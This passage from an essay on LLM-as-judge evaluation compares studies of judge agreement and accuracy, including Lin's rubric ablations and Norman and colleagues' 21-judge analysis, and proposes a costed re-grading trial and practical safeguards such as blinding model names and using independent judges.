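Lin also found no bias toward length or model family. Sonnet's answers were 2.3 times as long as Luna's, but their average scores were similar, at 87.5% and 86.8%. Luna's judges favoured Sonnet's answers by 1.2 points, while Sonnet's judges favoured them by only 0.3. Within each question, longer answers did tend to score higher, which Lin attributes to their covering more of what the question required.

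To find out what made the judges agree, Lin removed parts of the grading instructions for 12 questions. The measure of reliability here is the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when judges are interchangeable.

| What the judge received besides the question and answer | Reliability |
|---|---|
| Official answer, where one existed, and detailed criteria | 0.880 |
| Official answer only, where one existed | 0.888 |
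| Neither | 0.628 |

The official answer therefore accounted for nearly all of the difference. With neither the answer nor the criteria, scores also rose by 7.4 points. This agrees with a much older result from Zheng and colleagues, whose judge made fewer mistakes grading mathematics when it had a reference solution.

The 0.2% figure needs careful interpretation. Lin's calculation treats each answer to each question as a separate item, so the 95.6% includes differences between easy and hard questions. Judges can agree on which questions were answered badly and still disagree about which model did best.

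Judges also may not be interchangeable even when their identity explains little of the variance in verdicts. In the HealthBench data that Borgohain and Mariathas analysed, the physician's identity explained only 2.4% of that variance, yet physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Few physicians were consistently strict or lenient, but they differed about particular cases. In Lin's study, those case-by-case differences were small too, which makes its result more convincing.

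A bigger limitation is that no person marked the essays. The six models' essays scored within 4 points of one another whatever guidance the judges had, and the study can't show whether the essays were equally good or the judges were unable to tell them apart.

An official answer may also be less helpful when several answers are defensible. *SoK*, a review of legal grading (Nagl, 2026), describes a German mock exam in which 15 or 16 people graded each script with a model solution but no points scheme. On an 18-point scale, the highest and lowest grades for the same script were 6.47 points apart on average. Nagl concludes that a task-specific rubric does the most to bring LLM and human grades together.

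### Twenty-one judges on paired answers

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) reached a less reassuring conclusion in *Reliability without Validity*, which analyzed about 541,000 verdicts by 21 judges. The judges chose between two answers, using one general prompt for every question. The table shows the judges' agreement with the correct labels, measured by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

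| Test | What the labels record | Worst judge | Best judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Experts' preferences | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| JudgeBench | Objective correctness | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| RewardBench | A chosen answer and a rejected one | 0.62 | 0.90 |

The choice of judge made a very large difference on JudgeBench, which includes mathematics and programming. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench, which tests agreement with human preferences, but twentieth on JudgeBench. A good result on preferences is therefore poor evidence that a judge can recognise a correct answer.

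Repeating the test can't reveal this kind of weakness. Qwen 3 8B was almost perfectly consistent when it judged the same pairs again, but its choices were 19 percentage points away from an even split between the two positions, so it was repeating the same mistakes. This is a reason not to treat the agreement in Lin's study as proof of accuracy, although the blank and official answers rule out the crudest errors.

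Norman and colleagues point out that a judge with 85% raw agreement on MT-Bench has a kappa of only about 0.48, and attribute the difference to chance agreement of roughly one-third. But at that chance rate, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. The raw figure leaves out cases where people called a tie, which probably explains much of the gap.

They also found almost no correlation between an answer's length and the verdict, and concluded that length bias was small. But if the longer answers were often better, a fair judge would have shown a positive correlation. Lin's judges showed such a correlation with no sign of bias.

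The two studies are compatible because they cover different tasks. Lin's judges checked one answer at a time against guidance for that question, and all of them were recent, capable models. Norman and colleagues' judges chose between answers under general instructions. They ranged from small models to the best available in April 2026, with reasoning switched off. Evaluations that check answers against an official solution are close to Lin's task, while public preference arenas are close to MT-Bench. HealthBench and ResearchRubrics fall in between, since their criteria are specific but often require judgment.

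### A re-grading trial

Researchers could measure the effect of the safeguards by grading one set of stored answers in several ways. Suppose six models have each answered 500 questions, and every question has its own rubric. The trial below adds safeguards in stages, because ganzfeld laboratories changed many things at once and could not tell which changes had mattered.

| Condition | Judges and materials | Gradings |
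|---|---|---|
| Usual protocol | One judge from a contestant's developer, with the original answers | 3,000 |
| Repeat | The same again | 3,000 |
| Cues removed | The same judge, with plain text and no model names | 3,000 |
| Independent judges | Two judges from uninvolved developers, with the original answers | 6,000 |
| Full protocol | The two independent judges, with cues removed and criteria in two orders | 12,000 |
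| Mismatched control | All three judges, using a neighbouring question's rubric for 100 questions | 1,800 |

The repeat shows how much the results vary when nothing else changes. The researchers compare the gap between each pair of models under the usual protocol with the gap under the full one. If the change in the gap has a standard deviation of 20 points from question to question, 500 questions give an 80% chance of detecting an average change of 2.5 points. Allowing for all 15 pairs raises the detectable change to about 3.4 points. The 20-point figure is a guess, so a pilot with 50 questions should come first.

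The team should define a material change before grading begins. Reasonable definitions for the three kinds of change would be:

- **Scores:** a model crosses a threshold that the original report emphasised, such as 70%.
- **Ranking:** the gap between two models changes by at least 3 points, and the change is significant after correction for the 15 pairs.
- **Conclusions:** a result that was significant under the usual protocol disappears or reverses under the full one. The team lists these results in advance.

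The safeguards should be judged unnecessary only if the 95% interval for the change in every gap lies entirely within 3 points of zero. Failing to find a change isn't enough. With the assumed variation, each interval would extend about 1.8 points either side of the estimate, so the trial could meet this standard if the real changes were small.

The model calls would be cheap. If each grading requires reading 10,000 tokens, the 28,800 gradings add up to 288 million tokens. At the prices Norman and colleagues list for April 2026, reading them would cost about $290 with Claude Haiku 4.5 or $1,440 with Claude Opus 4.6, plus the cost of the judges' written output. Han and Kim spent about $157 on judging in a study that collected about 60,000 verdicts on shorter texts.

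If the two protocols favour different models, the trial won't show which protocol is right. To check, three experts could each compare the same 150 pairs of answers on which the protocols disagree, without knowing which protocol favoured which answer. Using people would cost far more. Each comparison in *GDPval* took over an hour, so these 450 comparisons might take 450 hours and cost $27,000 at $60 an hour. Short answers would be much quicker to compare.

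### What to adopt now

Several safeguards are easy enough to adopt that an evaluator needn't wait for such a trial. Replacing model names with random codes takes almost no effort. Comparing answers in both orders, adding an independent judge, and grading again with a shuffled rubric each double the number of calls. Xu and colleagues found that the order of a rubric's score options alone could change the top answer.

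A few dozen test cases can catch a poor judge early. Lin's tests with blank and official answers are easy to copy. Nagl describes how high-stakes exams include scripts with known scores to detect graders who become stricter or more lenient. An evaluator can do the same with answers that contain planted errors. Grading 100 questions with a mismatched rubric is also inexpensive.

Fixing the judge and the analysis in advance takes an hour or two. The evaluator can also save every verdict, including those the program could not read. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* treats records of unreadable output, fallback rules and intermediate verdicts as part of a judge's reliability, because other researchers need them to check the result.

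Having humans grade a sample of responses is worthwhile when a decision depends on a small lead or when no official answer exists. Plain-text versions work best as a second condition, graded alongside the responses in their original formatting.

Decoys that give an exact chance rate, redrawn targets and extra credit for rare matches are among parapsychology's best safeguards, but they require a hidden item, so they suit only matching tasks.
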